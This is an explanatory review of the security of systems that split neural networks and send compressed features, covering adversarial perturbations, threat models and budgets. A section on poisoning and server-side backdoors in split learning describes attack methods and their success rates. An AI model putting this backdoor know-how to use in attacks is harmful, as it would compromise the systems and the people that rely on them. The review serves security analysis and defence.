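# Security of systems that send compressed learned features instead of raw data

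## How machines send learned features instead of images

Cameras, phones and cars often lack the computing power to run a large neural network, so they usually compress the image and send it to a server that runs the network. Since the late 2010s, engineers have also built systems that split the network between the device and a receiver. The device runs the first layers and sends their numerical output to the receiver, which runs the remaining layers to produce the result. The transmitted numbers are called features, or latent representations. The part of the network on the device is called the head, the part at the receiver is the tail, and the layer where they divide is the split point.

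People cannot read learned features by eye, and the receiver has no picture to compare them with. An attacker on the link might alter the features or use them to reconstruct a private scene. An attacker who can change the image before it reaches the head might fool the system without touching the link, but the same danger exists when the device sends an ordinary picture. Judging the security of these systems therefore requires separating the weaknesses that come from sending features from those that come with any use of a neural network.

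### From camera to answer

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers of one byte each. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, write the head as a function H and the tail as a function T. The device computes z = H(x) from the photograph x and sends z to the server, which computes the prediction ŷ = T(z).

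Cutting an existing network in two rarely shrinks the data enough. ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer image classifier, outputs 802,816 numbers after its first group of layers, over five times as many as the input photograph contains, and software normally stores each number in four bytes. So designers add a bottleneck, a narrow layer trained to compress the features before they leave the device. They often replace the early layers with a small encoder that ends in the bottleneck.

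The device's neural network outputs a list of fractional numbers. *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to convert these numbers to bits. The device first rounds each number to an integer, a step called quantisation. A learned entropy model then estimates how probable each integer is. An integer with estimated probability P needs about −log₂ P bits, so one with a probability of 1 in 2 needs one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs ten. An arithmetic coder packs the integers into a bit stream whose length is close to the total of these bit counts.

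Message length varies with the picture, so an attacker can try to increase it. In experiments on unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, messages averaged 9.62 kilobytes with one entropy model and 11.65 kilobytes with a simpler one.

The encoder, decoder and entropy model train together. Rounding would block the gradients, the slopes that training follows to adjust a network, so random noise replaces rounding until training ends. Training minimises a measure of error plus β times the number of bits, so a larger β makes messages shorter but somewhat reduces accuracy.

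The sender then transmits the bits over the link like any other data, in packets protected by an error-correcting code and, if the operator has set it up, encryption. The receiver needs a copy of the sender's entropy model to turn the bits back into the original integers. A decoder expands the integers into features of the size the tail accepts, and the tail computes a score for each possible answer.

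Some systems tolerate heavy damage to the features in transit. Okada and Nishio add a small trainable module on the device that corrects the features before transmission. With it, their system stayed above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, while the simulated link lost 75% of its packets. This tolerance is useful on a poor radio link, but it also means that the tail will produce an answer from badly damaged features, and nothing in the ordinary data path will report the damage.

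### Why engineers divide the network

A neural network small enough to run entirely on the device loses accuracy, and sending full images to a server can take too long on a slow connection. Okada and Nishio trace the idea of splitting the network between device and server to Neurosurgeon, a system by Kang and colleagues that chose the dividing layer to suit the device and the state of the connection, which reduced both delay and energy use. Splitting also gives the server less work per image, which can make it less expensive to run.

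People often count privacy among the benefits, since the image never leaves the device. Okada and Nishio do not treat the split as a safeguard in itself, and they cite earlier work in which attackers rebuilt inputs from intermediate features. Where the split falls matters a great deal. An early split requires little computation on the device, but the features remain close to the raw image.

The same basic arrangement has several names. Split computing usually means dividing one neural network between a device and a server. In task-oriented communication, the sender should transmit only what the receiver needs for a given task, such as recognising an object. A single system may fit both descriptions.

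Semantic communication is a family of learned systems meant to convey content or meaning instead of exact bits. A conventional transmitter compresses the data, adds an error-correcting code and then maps the result to radio symbols. In deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), the best-known semantic communication technique, one neural network maps the data directly to radio symbols. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, model the received signal as r = |h|z + ω, where z is the list of transmitted symbols, h is the strength of the channel and ω is random noise. A second network reconstructs the source directly from r. Training the two networks together with simulated noise between them helps them cope with a bad channel. DeepJSCC doesn't round values to integers or use entropy coding, and it produces no exact bit string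 for a conventional checksum to cover.

In collaborative perception, cars or robots share sensor data, features or detections so that each can cover more than its own sensors reach. A June 2025 draft of *Study on 6G Use Cases and Service Requirements*, from the mobile network standards partnership 3GPP, describes one such system. When a car finds a region that its own sensors cannot cover, it asks the network for help. The base station authenticates the car and selects other vehicles nearby. These encode their sensor data into "semantic features", with details such as the size, position and velocity of objects, and transmit them. A decoder in the first car combines them with its own data into a more complete map. The draft also has the base station verify what the other vehicles send, but gives no method for doing so. A car that has passed authentication can still send false features, which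 is a different problem from an outsider with access to the link.

### The information bottleneck, shallow and deep

How does a network learn what to leave out? The standard answer is the information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps information about the task and discards other information about the input. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and Z the message. Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the number of bits that knowing A tells on average about B, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. The objective is to maximise

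I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X).

The first term rewards a message that helps predict the answer. The second, weighted by β, penalizes everything the message retains about the input. When β is 0, there is no penalty for sending the whole image, and when β is very high, the best message is an empty one. Nobody can compute either term exactly for real images, so training replaces the first with the ordinary classification loss and, in compression, the second with an estimate of the number of bits.

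Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* that the outcome depends heavily on where the bottleneck sits. Their deep variational information bottleneck (DVIB) sits at the second-to-last layer and is trained for one task with labelled answers. Their shallow variational bottleneck injection (SVBI) replaces only the layers before the network's first major block, which hold about 1% of the network's parameters. SVBI is trained without labels. Its small encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the early features of a large pretrained network, on the reasoning that a good copy will support the same tasks as the original features.

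For each method, they searched for the lowest bit rate at which the network still predicted about as well as before. The last column of the table is the shallow rate divided by the deep rate.

| Dataset | Classes | Shallow, bits per pixel | Deep, bits per pixel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.0829 | 0.0161 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 0.5677 | 0.0308 | 18 |
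| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 0.4321 | 0.0086 | 50 |
| ImageNet64 (ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels) | 1,000 | 1.2673 | 0.0115 | 110 |

On ImageNet64, the shallow bottleneck sends about 5,190 bits per picture and the deep one about 47. An uncompressed picture of that size takes 98,304 bits, but cameras compress their pictures, so this comparison overstates the savings from both methods. A better comparison is with the class label. Naming one class out of a thousand takes about ten bits, only about 37 fewer than the deep bottleneck sends.

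Sending features from the second-to-last layer gives a low rate, but the device has to run almost the whole network to compute them. It could then transmit the label instead with little extra work. According to Furutanpey and colleagues, compression is worthwhile only if the computing it requires uses fewer resources than the transmission it saves. Deeper encoders also add delay. A chip built for neural networks can do many operations in parallel, so a wide layer adds little delay, but successive layers have to wait for each other. Furutanpey and colleagues use a shallow encoder with roughly 100,000 to 150,000 parameters, which a modest device can run.

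A shallow encoder must send more bits than a deep one because it has fewer steps in which to separate relevant from redundant information, and because it must keep details that a single task could do without. A classifier that only distinguishes tree frogs from bullfrogs can rely on shape and dominant colour, but another tail fed by the same encoder might need the finer markings. Discarding detail might also remove an attacker's changes, but that needs separate evidence and seems less likely with shallow encoders. Much of the theory about robust bottlenecks assumes deep ones, so results for DVIB do not necessarily apply to the devices that people are likely to build.

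### Adversarial examples

In the early 2010s, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation, written δ.

Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size, called a norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An l∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in a picture by up to 4 of its 255 steps. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make small changes to many values or larger changes to a few. An ImageNet64 picture has 12,288 colour values. If they are scaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 4/255 gives an l2 size of about 1.74, and the same l2 budget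 would also allow three values to change from 0 to 1. A value of ε means little unless the norm is given, and budgets on pixels and features are not comparable because the two sets of numbers have different scales.

To find a good perturbation, an attacker usually follows the gradient. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error, and the attacker adjusts the input to increase it. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does so in one step:

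x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here J is the network's error on input x with correct answer y, and each value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), normally a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the result back whenever it exceeds the budget. Carlini and Wagner's method looks for a very small change that still causes the error. All three work on any input to a network, so an attacker on the link can apply them to z instead of x.

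These calculations assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can access only some of the model's inputs or outputs, and either sends it many queries or prepares the perturbation on a surrogate model, a similar network of their own, and hopes that it transfers. It is debatable which assumption suits split systems. Furutanpey and colleagues concentrate on white-box attacks because so many trained networks are public. Okada and Nishio expect companies to ship heads and tails as closed programs or inside hardware. Both can be right, since attackers can use a public network as a good surrogate for a closed product built on it.

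Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of correctly classified samples that it makes the model misclassify. Some papers report the drop in accuracy instead. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the drop is 60 percentage points, but the success rate is 75%, assuming the attack corrects no earlier mistakes.

A low success rate can also mean that the attack was bad. In gradient masking, a model looks robust because attacks cannot get useful gradients from it, though successful perturbations exist. The usual signs are results in the wrong order:

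- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one with the same budget;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited one fails to reach 100%.

Robustness results for systems that send compressed features deserve particular suspicion. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and many bottlenecks add random noise, which makes the gradient differ from one run to the next. A competent attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation and averages the gradient over the noise. An evaluation that skips these steps may overstate the model's robustness.

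### How close this is to use

A company that controls both the device and the server can already split a neural network between them and send the features over an ordinary internet connection without anyone's approval. Standards matter when the device and server come from different makers, and those standards are in draft.

Feature Coding for Machines (ISO/IEC 23888-4) is the standard for sending features that is nearest to completion. It comes from MPEG, the group behind most video compression standards, and will define a format and a decoding process for compressed features taken from video. MPEG issued a Committee Draft, an early formal text for review, at its 154th meeting, held from 27 April to 1 May 2026 (MPEG, 2026). The ballot on the draft opened on 9 May, according to *ISO/IEC CD 23888-4* (2026), an entry kept by ISS, Serbia's standards institute. MPEG did not announce a further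 step among the results of its July meeting. A sibling standard, which compresses video for machines to analyse and sends no features, is one stage ahead and became a Draft International Standard in January 2026. MPEG's documents call the part of the model on the device the "backbone" and the part on the server the "head", so MPEG's "head" is what split computing calls the "tail".

Once the format is final, adoption could be quick because it reuses video codecs that existing chips already contain. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (2025) compares codecs used inside the format. Replacing the recent VVC codec with the older HEVC raised the bit rate needed for equal task performance by 1.39% on average. Using the much older H.264 instead of VVC raised it by 32.28% on average, but by only 8.79% in object tracking. MPEG is also extending its standard for compressing neural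 networks to cover feature maps. The same amendment adds digital signatures, which MPEG describes as a check on network parameters and updates.

Mobile networks are further behind. 3GPP approved its 6G use-case study, TR 22.870, in March 2026. The study is over 590 pages long, according to TelecomTV's *3GPP* (2026), and Zhang, Shao and colleagues count two semantic communication use cases in it. *Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025) identifies shared perception among vehicles as a semantic communication proposal that 3GPP accepted. Acceptance does not commit 3GPP to much, since the only requirement that follows from the vehicle scenario in the June 2025 draft is that the network provide efficient mechanisms for devices to collaborate. That requirement does not mention features or learned encoders.

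Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization*, found proposals for split inference from Huawei and for joint source-channel coding from ZTE, Lenovo and Qualcomm. Much of the joint source-channel coding was meant for control signals, such as reports on channel quality. Panellists in an industry discussion, summarised in Next G Alliance's *Technology Roadmap Working Group*, disagreed on whether a semantic layer needs a standard and warned that an adversary could use such a layer to induce wrong decisions.

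Decisions on the 6G radio so far favour familiar methods. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June 2026, 3GPP had agreed to extend its existing family of error-correcting codes and was leaving AI models themselves outside the standard. This is a problem for DeepJSCC, whose encoder and decoder have to train as a pair. One maker's encoder does not yet reliably work with another's decoder, which is why 3GPP has trials of cross-vendor training. The first 6G specifications are due to freeze between March 2027 and March 2029, with commercial launch around 2030. DeepJSCC for images has no agreed place in those specifications, whereas split computing can run over existing networks.

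## Where an attacker can act and what each threat model assumes

When a phone runs its whole neural network, an attacker has little to target beyond the camera and the phone itself. Splitting the network between the phone and a server adds the server, the link to it and often an outside supplier who trained the encoder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, influence the system or take data out.

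An attacker who reaches one of these points may still be unable to do much there, so researchers also specify a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For split systems, it helps to divide the capabilities into the attacker's position, the actions they can take there and any constraints on those actions.

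Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, specify all five. Their attacker is a man in the middle, someone on the link who can read and change what passes without either end noticing. This attacker adds a perturbation δ to the features and wants any wrong answer. Four of the ten attack methods in the study are white-box and six are black-box. The constraint is the size of δ. With head H and tail T, an attack on a picture x of class y succeeds if

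T(H(x) + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The attacker in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) has the same position but can overwrite the whole message. Both papers study "a man in the middle", but a success rate from one is a poor guide to the other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, argues that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and are not directly comparable across threat models.

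Researchers disagree about whether white-box attacks suit split systems, but a rule from Carlini and colleagues mostly resolves the question for anyone testing a defence. The rule is to assume that the attacker knows the design and to rely only on secrets that are easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. An encoder installed on a million phones does not, because any owner can feed it pictures and record the features, and replacing it means updating every phone and the matching decoder.

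An attacker may want a wrong output, extra resource use or disclosure. A wrong output can be any error (an untargeted attack) or one the attacker chose in advance (a targeted attack), such as an empty road where there is a pedestrian. Extra resource use means more bits to send, more computation or a longer wait, and it can occur even when every answer is correct. Disclosure means the attacker learns something about the scene, the training data or the model. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists task degradation, steering of the receiver's interpretation and leakage as the primary objectives in semantic communication. The first two are wrong outputs. The list omits extra resource use, although a learned entropy model makes it a natural target.

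### The same attacker with a raw image

The link to a server is exposed whether it carries ordinary photographs or learned features, but papers on split computing often treat this exposure as a consequence of splitting. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, for example, argue that sending features over a wireless network lets an adversary intercept them and attack the tail. To isolate what splitting changes, one can compare the attacker's power in the split system with its power when the device sends the image in a conventional format such as JPEG, keeping the attacker, recognition network and encryption the same.

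| Position | Attacker's power if the device sent the image | Inherited weakness | New with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene or sensor input | About the same for wrong outputs, less for extra cost | Altered objects and pictures that fool the network | A learned bit rate that the attacker can search for costly inputs |
| Sending device | Slightly less | False data from a captured device | A copy of the encoder to steal |
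| Reader of the link | More | Theft of the picture | Clues about the encoder, but nothing extra about the scene |
| Writer on the link | Slightly less | Substitution of another picture | Features that no picture produces, which nobody can inspect by eye |
| Radio transmitter | The same on a digital link, less than with DeepJSCC | Jamming | Interference that steers a neural decoder |
| Legitimate participant | Slightly less | False data sent with valid credentials | False features fitted to the receiver's network |
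| Server | More | Control over the answer | Indirect influence on the device's encoder, if the two train together |
| Trainer or supplier of the codec | Less | A backdoor in the recognition network | A backdoor in the codec, which many receivers may share |

An attacker at the scene needs no access to any machine. *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small deceptive object placed in front of a surveillance camera. Such an object can also fool a network that receives the full photograph, so the risk of a wrong answer is not specific to systems that send compressed features, though a bottleneck may increase or reduce it. An attacker can also make the message longer. This risk is only partly new, because a JPEG file also grows when the picture has more fine detail. A learned entropy model makes it easier to find a faint change that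 lengthens the message, because the attacker can follow the gradient of the predicted bit count just as they would follow the gradient of the error.

Someone who controls the sending device can transmit whatever they like under either design, but a split device also contains part of the model, whereas a camera that uploads JPEG files holds none of the recognition network. An attacker who steals the head can learn how every other device with the same encoder maps pictures to features. The attacker could gain more from a shallow encoder such as SVBI's, which imitates a large pretrained network, because if that network is public, they can download a tail that fits.

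Sending features instead of pictures helps the defender against an attacker who reads the link. The head computes the features from the picture, z = H(x), so they reveal no more about the scene than the picture does, and usually far less. Features become the greater danger if an operator encrypts pictures but sends features unencrypted, assuming that nobody can interpret them.

An attacker who can alter data on the link gains something from splitting the network. If the device sends pictures, the attacker can substitute any picture x′, and the later layers then receive H(x′). If the device sends features, the attacker can deliver any z that the format can express, which includes every H(x′) as well as values that no picture would produce. This adds little when the goal is crude, because replacing a street scene with a photograph of an empty road already changes the answer. The bigger gain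 is that the tampering is harder to notice. An operator can look at a suspicious photograph, but can't interpret a list of features unless a decoder can turn it back into a picture.

An attacker with a nearby radio transmitter can add a signal to whatever arrives at the receiver. On an ordinary digital link, whether it carries photographs or features, the error-correcting code removes small disturbances and a checksum catches most of the remaining damage, so the receiver loses packets but seldom accepts altered ones. In DeepJSCC, the disturbance goes straight into a neural network, and the attacker can shape the disturbance to have a particular effect. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe semantic jamming, in which the interference distorts the features that represent a chosen object or command.

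A legitimate participant, such as a car in a collaborative perception group, holds valid keys. If it is dishonest, it can send a doctored photograph or an invented list of detections as easily as false features. A receiving car can check a reported position fairly directly against its own sensor readings, but it must run features through a network to find out what they represent. By then, false features may already have influenced the combined map.

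The server can return any answer, whether it receives photographs or compressed features. Photographs also reveal the scene, so sending features instead gives the server less information.

Replacing JPEG with a learned codec changes the supplier's position the most, because a malicious supplier can hide a trigger in the codec's trained weights, which JPEG doesn't have. Zhang, Liang and colleagues note that engineers often reuse semantic encoders and decoders across tasks, so a compromise in training can affect several functions. A public learned codec also gives every attacker an exact copy of the first stage. JPEG is public too, but a learned encoder is a neural network and therefore has adversarial examples, and a perturbation prepared on a shared encoder may work against every tail that depends on it.

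### Why make only a small change?

Most experiments on altered features limit the attacker to a perturbation budget. This limit is odd for an attacker who can rewrite packets on the link, because they can replace the entire contents and the receiver has no original to compare them with.

The dispute over limits on attackers began with ordinary images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ranked attackers by what they may do. The most restricted attacker is given a picture and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. A less restricted one may make visible changes if the content survives, as when someone crops a pirated boxing match to get past a copyright filter. Others may build an input from scratch, provided that it looks unsuspicious or carries some payload, such as an advertisement. The least restricted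 attacker may submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make undetectable changes. They pointed out that an attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it, as in the familiar example.

They also objected to using norms to measure what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change in any lp norm.

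The case for a budget is even weaker for features. Nobody looks at them, so the original reason for requiring small changes doesn't apply. Features also have no natural scale. A colour value runs from 0 to 1, but a feature has no explicit limit except that of the number format, as Zhang, Abdi and colleagues acknowledge. A budget of 0.1 might therefore be enormous at one layer and trivial at another.

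Zhang, Abdi and colleagues reply that researchers already use lp budgets in fields where no person inspects the data, such as cybersecurity and wireless communication. They regard the bounded attack as a worst case for resilience, and so as "an essential starting point". "Starting point" is the better description, because the attack looks for the worst perturbation only within the budget, and an attacker without a budget can do at least as much damage.

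Testing a system against bounded perturbations is informative mainly when the system fails. Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness to bounded perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a system vulnerable to bounded perturbations is almost certainly vulnerable to realistic attacks too. On an unprotected link, this vulnerability follows directly, because an attacker who can send anything can send any perturbation that succeeded in the test. The argument is weaker for an attacker with a radio transmitter, which may be unable to produce that perturbation. The operator of an unprotected link learns very little from a pass, because the attacker can exceed the test's perturbation budget, or record the features of an empty road and replay them later with no knowledge of neural networks.

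Message authentication codes make it seem even less plausible that an attacker could alter the transmitted features, but only slightly. A working code rejects a one-bit change as reliably as a wholly new message, so an attacker without the key can't get either change accepted. If there is no working code, the attacker can make both.

Some attackers do face real limits. A transmitter has finite power, and this translates directly into a norm. If the attacker's average power per symbol is at most P over n symbols, then

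‖δ‖₂² ≤ nP,

which is an l2 budget of √(nP). Sagduyu and colleagues state the strength of their radio attack as a perturbation-to-noise ratio, the attacker's power divided by that of the background noise. With 40 symbols, a setting from their experiments, an attacker exactly as strong as the noise has an l2 budget of about 6.3 times the noise's standard deviation. Power isn't the only limit. Zhang, Liang and colleagues add bandwidth, modulation, coding and the statistics of the channel, so an l2 budget alone probably flatters the attacker.

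A detector at the receiver also restricts the attacker, who must then send features that the detector accepts. Those features need not be close to the originals in any norm, so an experiment should let the attacker optimise against the detector itself instead of substituting a small ε for it. If the receiver reconstructs a picture for someone to look at, how noticeable the change is matters again, but it should be measured in the picture rather than in the features.

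### Poisoned features and backdoors in training

Split computing normally uses a pretrained network. In split learning, the parties train the network while it is divided between them. A client sends features computed from its private data, the server finishes the calculation and returns gradients, and the client uses them to adjust the head. In the basic version, the client also sends the correct labels.

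Poisoning means corrupting this training, either to make the model worse or to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. A backdoor's success rate is the share of trigger-containing inputs that produce this answer.

A malicious client can poison its own pictures or labels, as it could if it uploaded them to a central server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which malicious clients sent false labels. Recall for a class (the share of its examples that the model recognises) fell by 12.58% when 10% of clients were malicious and by up to 47.31% when half were. Such poisoning is harder for the server to notice than in central training because, as *Oops!... They Stole it Again*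 (2025) points out, the server never sees the raw data.

A client can also alter the features it sends without changing its data, which is possible only because the network is split. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) cites VILLAIN, an attack that tunes the malicious features to escape detection. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another attack, which it calls smash poisoning, in which the client uses gradients from earlier rounds to push its features in the direction that raises the error. As a defence, *SecureSplit* (2026) proposes that the server filter out poisoned features, and it assumes that most of the training data is honest.

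A server that runs the tail can already return any answer, so it gains little from planting a backdoor while it keeps that role. The backdoor matters if the finished model is handed to someone else, such as a trusted third party that stores both halves. Under central training, the server could add triggers to the pictures, but in split learning it has neither the pictures nor the head, and can influence the head only through the gradients it returns.

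*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tested two ways around this. In the first, the server secretly ran a client on poisoned data, averaged its error with the honest client's and sent the resulting gradients to both. In the second, the server trained a network, an autoencoder, to make clean features resemble those of pictures with a trigger, and passed the honest client's features through it. The trigger was a large 8-by-8-pixel square. The first method reached 100% success on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 78.7% on CIFAR-10 in one network split after its first layer, but it failed in most other settings. The second method's success rate mostly stayed near zero.

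Their explanation is that the update to a weight in the head depends on the gradient arriving from the server multiplied by the output of the preceding layer. The server chooses the gradient, but the layer's output comes from the client's clean pictures, so the server cannot make the head learn a trigger that the head never sees. MNIST was an exception, they suggest, because a shallow head passes such simple patterns on almost intact, and the server's half can learn to recognise the trigger.

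Later attacks did better. *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained a shadow model on the server to encode the trigger, then steered the client's head to imitate it. It reported success rates of 92.8% on MNIST and 91.8% on CIFAR-10, using 500 and 2,500 of the attacker's own images, respectively. In *Dullahan* (2024), the server has no access to the labels. It does not interfere with the joint training and puts the backdoor directly into its own half of the network.

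Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), in *IBAS*, start by building a copy of the head. The server freezes its own half and trains the copy on public pictures until the two work together. If it doesn't know how deep the client's head is, it trains deeper and deeper copies until the error stops falling. It then runs pictures containing the trigger through the copy, puts the resulting features in place of one of the 32 sets in each batch, and changes that set's label to the target class. They compared the result with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, where the network was 87.20% accurate without any attack. These are the figures for a simple patch trigger:

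| Method | Accuracy on clean pictures, % | Backdoor success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the raw training pictures | 86.23 | 99.12 |
| Hidden client, Tajalli and colleagues | 80.40 | 11.91 |
| Autoencoder, Tajalli and colleagues | 10.49 | 92.42 |
| Shadow model, Yu and colleagues | 38.74 | 83.80 |
| Copied head, Xi and colleagues | 86.22 | 96.92 |

The autoencoder's 92.42% came with an accuracy of 10.49%, which is close to guessing among ten classes, so it is not a useful success. The network had stopped working and was probably giving the target class for nearly every input. Tajalli and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with normal accuracy and almost no backdoor. The shadow model also did much worse than Yu and colleagues reported. Xi and colleagues reran these methods on a different network as competitors to their own, so the table is weak evidence about how the older attacks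 rank.

It is better evidence that a server can plant a backdoor without seeing the training pictures, at least under conditions that favour the attacker. The server received the labels, and its 10,000 "public" pictures came from the same dataset as the client's 40,000. With a subtler trigger that slightly warps the picture, the attack's success rate fell to 77.85%, compared with 99.92% for an attacker who could poison the raw pictures.

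## Small changes to features in transit

A network trained without a backdoor can still receive altered features when it is in use. In 2023, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues posted the fullest study of small alterations, and in 2025 they published a version in the journal *Computer Networks*. They claim that features are harder to attack than pictures, and that features from deeper layers are harder still. A narrower bottleneck should also help, until it reduces the network's accuracy too much. If this is right, a designer could gain some security just by choosing the split point and the width of the bottleneck well.

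The experiments show large differences between layers, but the proofs don't explain them. Much of the difference could come from the units the study uses to measure the attacker's budget.

### The information argument

The argument treats the correct label Y, the picture X and the features Z as a chain, Y → X → Z, in which the head computes the features from the picture alone. A standard theorem about such chains, the data-processing inequality, holds that no computation on X can add information about Y. With Ŷ for the network's answer,

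I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ).

Zhang and colleagues use I(Y;Z), which they write as I(Y;T), to measure robustness at the layer where the network divides. They chose this measure because it is an upper bound on I(Y;Ŷ), the information that the answer carries about the label.

If an attack drives I(Y;Z) low enough, errors are unavoidable because the features no longer contain enough information to tell the classes apart. A high I(Y;Z) doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because mutual information measures what the best possible decoder could recover, and the tail is a fixed decoder trained on clean features. For example, an attack that made a two-class tail classify every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat would reduce accuracy to zero without removing any information about the class.

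The measure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion about depth. The data-processing inequality implies that early layers hold at least as much information about the label as late ones, so ranking layers by I(Y;Z) on clean features would make the earliest layer the most robust. The main theorem avoids this problem by comparing two attacks at the same layer.

Let X′ be a picture that an attacker has altered, Z′ the features that the head computes from it, and Z* the features of a clean picture after an attacker on the link has altered them. The theorem needs a notion of distortion, and Zhang and colleagues use I(X;Y|Z), the information that the picture still offers about the label to someone who already has the features. In a chain, this equals the information lost between the picture and the features, so the two distortions are

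D(input) = I(X′;Y) − I(Y;Z′)

D(link) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z*).

Setting them equal and rearranging gives

I(Y;Z*) − I(Y;Z′) = I(X;Y) − I(X′;Y) ≥ 0.

The last step uses the data-processing inequality again, because altering a picture can't add information about its label. Attackers usually use the correct label to compute the change, which breaks the chain the inequality assumes, but the inequality still holds because each picture in these datasets has a single label. So at equal distortion, features altered on the link keep at least as much information about the label as the features of an altered picture.

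The algebra is correct, but the result follows from how distortion is defined. D(link) measures all the information lost between the clean picture and the altered features, while D(input) measures only what is lost after the attacker has altered the picture. Suppose that a clean picture holds 3 bits about its label. An input attack removes 1 bit and the head loses another, so 1 bit reaches the tail and D(input) is 1. A link attack with a distortion of 1 removes 1 of the 3 bits and leaves 2. The features look more robust because the input attack destroyed 2 bits in total and the link attack destroyed 1. If the total losses were equal, both attacks would leave the same amount of information.

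The corollary about depth comes from the same proof, with one layer's features in place of the picture and the next layer's features in place of Z. At equal distortion, an attack on the earlier layer leaves no more information than an attack on the later one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a small loss growing as it passes through the network. That is reasonable to expect of perturbations, but the inequality doesn't establish it.

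### Equal budgets and the choice of units

No experiment in the study holds distortion equal. All of them hold ε equal, and ε depends on the units of the features.

Suppose that the device multiplies every feature by a constant c before sending it and the tail divides by c on arrival. If the attacker adds δ in between, the tail computes

T((cH(x) + δ)/c) = T(H(x) + δ/c).

If the sender multiplies the features by c and the receiver undoes the scaling, every clean answer stays the same, and an attacker who can send anything can do as much damage as before. But an attack with budget ε now does only what an attack with budget ε/c did before. With c = 100, the system would appear 100 times as robust without any real improvement. The effect is larger in the study's l2 experiments, where ε is the mean squared change per value, so multiplying the features by c has the same effect as dividing the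 budget by c².

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, use an inequality that shows where the sensitivity goes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a divided network,

L(whole network) ≤ L(tail) × L(head).

Scaling the features by c multiplies the head's Lipschitz constant by c and divides the tail's by c, so their product doesn't change. An attack on the features tests only the tail's constant, which a designer can make arbitrarily small by increasing c.

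Multiplying Z by c does not change the mutual information I(Y;Z). *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) points out that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, and multiplying by c is invertible. The success rate at a given ε can still change a lot, so I(Y;Z) can't be a measure of robustness to ε-bounded changes.

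Amjad and Geiger criticized training with the information bottleneck objective, showing that it doesn't distinguish a robust classifier from a fragile one. In one of their examples, a single neuron can separate two clusters of points in a plane by adding both coordinates or by using only one, and the objective has the same value for both solutions. But the neuron that adds the coordinates misclassifies a slightly noisy point that the one-coordinate neuron classifies correctly.

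Their objection is weaker for networks that add noise to the features, as many learned bottlenecks do. Noise of a fixed size gives the features a scale, because larger features stand out from it more clearly. Rounding has a similar effect in a system with an entropy model, because multiplying the features by c before rounding them to integers adds roughly log₂ c bits per value. The rounding step would be a sensible unit for ε in such systems, but Zhang and colleagues use the raw values.

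They checked their measure on a small network because estimating mutual information in a large one is an open problem. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, and it was 99.42% accurate. They then ran PGD under the l∞ norm on the pictures and on the output of the second layer, and estimated I(Y;Z) with five published estimators. The table gives the accuracy and the estimates from one of these, CPC.

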